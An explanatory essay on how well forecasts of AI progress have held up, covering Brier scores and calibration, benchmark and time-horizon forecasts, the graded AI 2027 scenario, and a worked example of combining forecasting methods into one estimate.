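Someone who expects AGI in the 2040s can also predict how a model will score on a test next year, or how much AI companies will earn. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes LEAP, a panel that collects such forecasts from 339 experts every month.

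The usual measure for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome:

Brier score = Σ(*p* − *o*)² / *N*

Here *p* is the probability the forecaster gave, *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and *N* is the number of questions. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1. Answering 50% every time gives 0.25.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers a survey in which 421 people made predictions for the end of 2025, including whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models are.

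| OpenAI's rating for | Median forecast of a rise | Outcome | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 60% | Rose | 0.16 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | 30% | Rose | 0.49 |
| Acting autonomously | 65% | Rose | 0.12 |

The average is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time, but three questions are far too few to judge anyone by. A fourth question, about persuasion, has no score because OpenAI dropped that category during the year.

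Forecasters can't improve their expected Brier score by exaggerating. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely and says so expects a score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², or 0.21. If they say 100% instead, they expect a worse score of 0.30.

A forecaster is well calibrated if the events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Checking this requires stated probabilities. The State of AI Report, an annual review, has graded 69 of its year-ahead predictions and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That 48% hit rate would show excellent calibration if the writers had given each prediction even odds, but poor calibration if they had been sure of them all. For forecasts of numbers and dates, about 80% of outcomes should fall inside the forecaster's 80% ranges.

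The answers to forecasting questions about AI also tend to be related, because one good new model can raise the scores on every test at once. A forecaster who was wrong about ten benchmarks in the same year may therefore have made only one mistake.

### The record on capabilities

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied 95 older predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. According to Sarma and colleagues, Armstrong and Sotala couldn't distinguish the experts' predictions from those of non-experts, or from earlier predictions that had already failed. People tended to choose a date 15 to 25 years ahead, no matter when they made the prediction. But the dataset was small, and most old predictions were informal remarks about a vague goal. The study is good evidence that people used to guess, but weaker evidence about forecasts with defined milestones and published reasoning.

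Researchers have sometimes done well on narrower questions. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked 32 milestones from AI Impacts' 2016 survey about six years later and judged the forecasts "just right" overall.

Most forecasters have since underestimated progress on benchmarks. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, tracked forecasts of benchmark scores from 2021 to 2023. Sarma and colleagues report that scores on MATH, a set of difficult mathematics problems, were far higher than most forecasters had thought plausible. Superforecasters were the furthest off. By the second year, machine-learning researchers' forecasts had improved, but superforecasters' forecasts were still too low.

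The same thing happened in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the scores that language models later achieved.

| Benchmark | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
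| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |

If we treat each result as a yes-or-no event that happened, the experts' Brier score is 0.50 and the superforecasters' is 0.77. But these three questions stand out because the results were surprising. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups did about equally well over all 38 questions settled by mid-2025, which also covered subjects such as climate change and nuclear war.

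Todd compared forecasts with events over the 18 months to October 2026, including his own answers as a LEAP panellist.

| Question | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test | Todd | 32% by end of 2026 | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd | 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
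| 80% time horizon | Most forecasters | 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters | 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open mathematics problem | AI researchers, December 2024 | About 2054 | September 2026 |

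Todd's forecasts for both tests were higher than most other people's, so the typical panellist was further off. He did better on time horizons, where he predicted six hours by the end of 2026. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, but their record was far better than that of executives who made predictions about self-driving cars. Todd's rule of thumb is that what company leaders said would happen in six months usually took between six and 18 months.

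He gives two reasons for his own errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often put his forecast halfway between the fast trend and the older, slower one. He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. A rise from 2% to 4% roughly doubles the odds of a correct answer, and the same doubling from 10% gives nearly 20%. A forecaster who instead adds two points and predicts 12% will be far too low.

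These errors were avoidable. Respondents to Epoch AI's survey, half of whom expected HLMI by 2030, gave a median forecast of 40% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025, and the result was 40.7%. Their forecast was also close on a test of machine-learning research. Their forecasts were too low for computer use (60% forecast, 72.6% actual) and cybersecurity (62%, 82%), and too high for software repairs (88%, 80.9%). Many of them had followed AI closely for work, which may explain why they did better than the panel.

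### Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted the longest 50% time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. The leading model's time horizon was then about five hours. The trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year, but she set her median higher, at 24 hours, because growth might have sped up. Her 20th percentile was about 15 hours and her 80th was about 40.

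Within weeks METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), Cotra called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that the figure would pass 100 hours. She thought the 12-hour estimate was too noisy to take literally and gave more weight to the 19 tasks that would take people longer than eight hours, 14 of which the model had solved at least some of the time.

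Cotra also suspected that very long tasks are easier for AI than their length suggests. People can usually split a project that takes months into shorter jobs, though they can't usefully divide the debugging of a single failed test. AI that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might therefore manage much larger projects by dividing them up. She doubted that this would work completely, because somebody has to understand the whole project well enough to divide it.

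Her original forecast implied only about a 1% chance of a horizon over 100 hours, if we fit a bell curve to the logarithm of the horizon using her median and 80th percentile. A month later, her central guess was over 100 hours. Such a large change suggests that her first range was too narrow.

However, the revision may have gone too far. If the working week reported for GPT-6 Astra means 40 hours at 50% success, it matches her original 80th percentile and is well short of the 100 hours in her revised forecast. METR had changed its tasks by then, so the result is not a clean test of either forecast.

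Cotra more than quadrupled her time-horizon forecast but hardly changed her forecast for the full automation of AI research. In January she had given this a 10% chance of happening by the end of 2026. Other forecasters told her that was high, but after the new measurement she again thought it was about right. Research also takes judgement and creativity, which the time horizon doesn't measure.

### The pace of AI 2027

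In February 2026, AI Futures Project scored its own scenario, *AI 2027*, by comparing the actual pace of change with the pace it had predicted. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that progress on the measurable predictions was about 65% as fast as in the scenario.

The figure depends on how the forecasters average the predictions. Seven of the 15 were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. Averaging all 15 equally gives 75%, but the forecasters averaged by category to stop computing power from dominating. This is reasonable, since their main uncertainty is what a given amount of computing power will achieve, but they chose this method after seeing the results.

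The scenario's predictions also varied widely in accuracy. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, against a predicted $18 billion. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, the test of software repairs, was predicted to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 but reached only 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. The graph first published with the scenario contained an error, so either of two curves could count as its prediction for time horizons. Time horizons were growing at 1.04 times the pace of one curve and 0.66 times the pace of the other.

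A pace can be turned into a date:

new date = start + (date in scenario − start) / pace.

The scenario appeared in April 2025 and had AI automating all coding around January 2027, 21 months later. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this would take 32 months, until December 2027. The AI Futures Project moved the date to mid-2028 after allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff. By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues had raised the estimate of the pace to between 70% and 90%, which gives a date between March and October 2027 without the allowance for slower growth.

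The method is useful because a detailed scenario makes many predictions that can be proved wrong long before the scenario ends. Its weakness is that it assumes every part of the timeline stretches by the same factor. In the scenario, progress speeds up sharply once AI automates coding, so being on schedule before then is little evidence about what happens afterward.

*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) is a simpler check of *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027. It grades three of the essay's eight main predictions as on track and one as clearly wrong, and leaves four undecided. It also states in advance what evidence would reverse each grade, which makes it harder to change the standard later.

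### Jobs, growth and long-range dates

Forecasts about the wider economy have been more accurate. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. Some forecasts overestimated change outside the laboratory. In Epoch AI's survey, the median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* describes a similar pattern in an earlier contest, where forecasters underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing power and research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic measures.

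Revenue is the big exception. Epoch AI's respondents expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined $16 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2025, but the companies reached $30.4 billion. Sales can grow quickly from a small base without showing up in national statistics.

Correctly predicting that the economy would look normal in 2026 is weak evidence of foresight, because almost everyone predicted it. Someone who expects AI to transform the economy in 2035 and someone who expects it in 2070 would both have been right so far, and the forecasts that could distinguish between them have not yet resolved.

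Benchmark results don't separate them well either. In Epoch AI's survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than the rest, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Epoch AI points out that someone can expect fast progress on benchmarks and still expect HLMI to take decades if they think benchmarks are a poor guide to it.

Suppose a forecaster expects AI to be capable of most office work in ten years and to be doing it 15 years after that. If the benchmark record persuades them that capability will arrive twice as fast, the first wait falls to five years, but the total falls only from 25 years to 20, because benchmark scores give no evidence about the 15-year lag. The recent misses are a good reason to move capability dates earlier, especially for work that a computer can check, and a much weaker reason to move dates for the whole economy. A forecaster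 also shouldn't correct for the same bias twice. Todd says he had fixed his two mistakes by the end of 2025 and his later forecasts were more accurate.

AI forecasters have the same gap in their record. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that they now match or beat the best people on standard questions. In the latest contest on the forecasting platform Metaculus, ten professionals still scored slightly higher than the ten best bots, but the difference could easily be chance. Standard questions usually have answers within months, however, and Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* says that the longer-range questions on one major test of AI forecasters are still pending. Good Judgment has an interest in saying this because it sells human forecasts, but it is correct.

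### What RAND found missing

Sarma and colleagues' review, published by the research organisation RAND, rates the evidence that forecasters use on how consistent and independent each signal is, not how well it predicts AGI. It gives the highest rating to trends in computing power, investment by companies and the general shift towards earlier dates, and the lowest to specific dates and economic forecasts. Language models drafted most of the review's text, and the human authors checked and revised it.

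The top rating for the shift towards earlier dates seems too high. Survey respondents, bettors and modellers all saw the same new AI models come out, so their agreement partly reflects the same evidence counted several times. Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasters and AI companies share social circles and incentives, which can make them all wrong in the same direction.

The gaps they identify are easier to agree with. Small teams build the influential models, and nobody has systematically replicated them or tried to find where they fail. No model with tested inputs connects AI capabilities to economic outcomes. AI companies hold the best data on how much AI contributes to AI research, as METR's heavily redacted assessment of Anthropic later illustrated. Nobody has worked out how much a good record on one-year questions should count when weighting a twenty-year forecast.

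### Combining the methods

Until somebody fills those gaps, a forecaster has to combine the methods partly by judgement. Suppose the question is when AI will do half of all office work. The numbers that follow are invented.

The forecaster first converts every method's forecast to the same milestone, which here is AI that can do 90% of office tasks more cheaply than people. Dates for the automated coder have to move later because most office work isn't programming, and dates for HLMI have to move earlier because HLMI includes physical work. Dates from prediction platforms also need converting. According to Sarma and colleagues, the Metaculus community's date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, but the platform's criteria are easier to meet than many definitions of AGI.

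This milestone covers capability only. Adoption comes in later, so a survey answer that already allows for slow adoption would count the lag twice.

| Method | By 2030 | By 2035 | By 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizons | 45% | 70% | 80% |
| Coding uplift | 50% | 75% | 88% |
| Training compute | 25% | 65% | 78% |
| Average of the three trends | 40% | 70% | 82% |
| Expert survey | 10% | 30% | 50% |
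| Reference class | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| Weighted forecast | 24% | 46% | 60% |
| After widening | 25% | 44% | 56% |

Next, the forecaster checks which methods share inputs. Time horizons, uplift and training compute all reflect the same few companies building larger models with better algorithms, so the forecaster averages them and treats the result as one method. Otherwise, the forecast would depend on how many versions of the trend people had published. For example, averaging all five methods equally gives 50% by 2035. Adding seven more trend models with similar results would raise that to 62%, even though they contain almost no new information.

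Forecasters can easily overlook inputs that their methods share. Kokotajlo treated the pace of *AI 2027* as further support for the dates he had got in August from time horizons, uplift and revenue, although that pace is calculated partly from the same three measures. Similarly, a forecaster who raised the table's reference-class figures because of recent time horizons would be counting the trend twice.

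The weights come next. This forecaster gives the trends 50%, the survey 30% and the reference class 20%, which makes the chance by 2035

0.5 × 70% + 0.3 × 30% + 0.2 × 10% = 46%.

Past accuracy is a sensible basis for weights. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the ten best bots in the Metaculus contest scored 0.26 points per question below the professionals, while a team of all 274 bots scored 12.08 below. But a short record supports only a modest difference in weight. In the 2022 tournament, the experts' probabilities for the three benchmark results were 2.3, 3.5 and 2.2 times the superforecasters'. Multiplying these ratios favours the experts by 17 to 1, but the figure is closer to 2.6 to 1 if the three results were a single surprise about language models.

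The forecaster then widens the result to allow for errors that all the methods might share. One wrong assumption about algorithms moved the biological anchors forecast by more than a decade. Brendan Halstead, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, made this kind of adjustment in August. The group's model gave him a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, and he lowered these to 60% and 80%. He moved probability only towards later dates, but the surprises in mathematics show that progress can also come sooner than forecast.

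In the example, the forecaster allows a 20% chance that the methods are badly wrong. If they are, the forecaster puts 30% on arrival by 2030, 35% by 2035 and 40% by 2045. Including this possibility makes both very early and very late dates more likely in the combined forecast. The figures change by only a few percentage points, because the methods disagree and their mixture already covers a wide range of dates. Widening the forecast matters more for someone who relies on a single model.

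Adoption comes last. For AI to be doing half of office work by 2045, it must become capable early enough and then spread fast enough. Suppose the chance of spreading in time is 70% if capability arrives by 2030, 50% if it arrives in 2031–2035 and 10% if it arrives in 2036–2045. The widened forecast puts 25%, 19% and 12% on those periods, so the answer is

0.25 × 70% + 0.19 × 50% + 0.12 × 10% = 28%.

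That is half of the 56% chance that AI will be capable of the work by then.

A forecaster should also write down now what would change the forecast. Sarma and colleagues suggest two signs that would count against late dates: AI that completes several-week software projects without help, and AI that has substantially automated more than half of AI research. If GPT-6 Astra's horizon really is a working week, the first may appear soon.

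For adoption, this forecaster might choose the share of working hours in which people use AI in 2030. They give a 25% chance that the share will be at least 20%, in which case they would raise their forecast from 28% to 40%. Otherwise they would lower it to 24%. Weighted by their probabilities, the two possible forecasts must average to the present one, as they do here (0.25 × 40% + 0.75 × 24% = 28%). If they averaged 35%, the forecaster would have reason to raise the forecast today.
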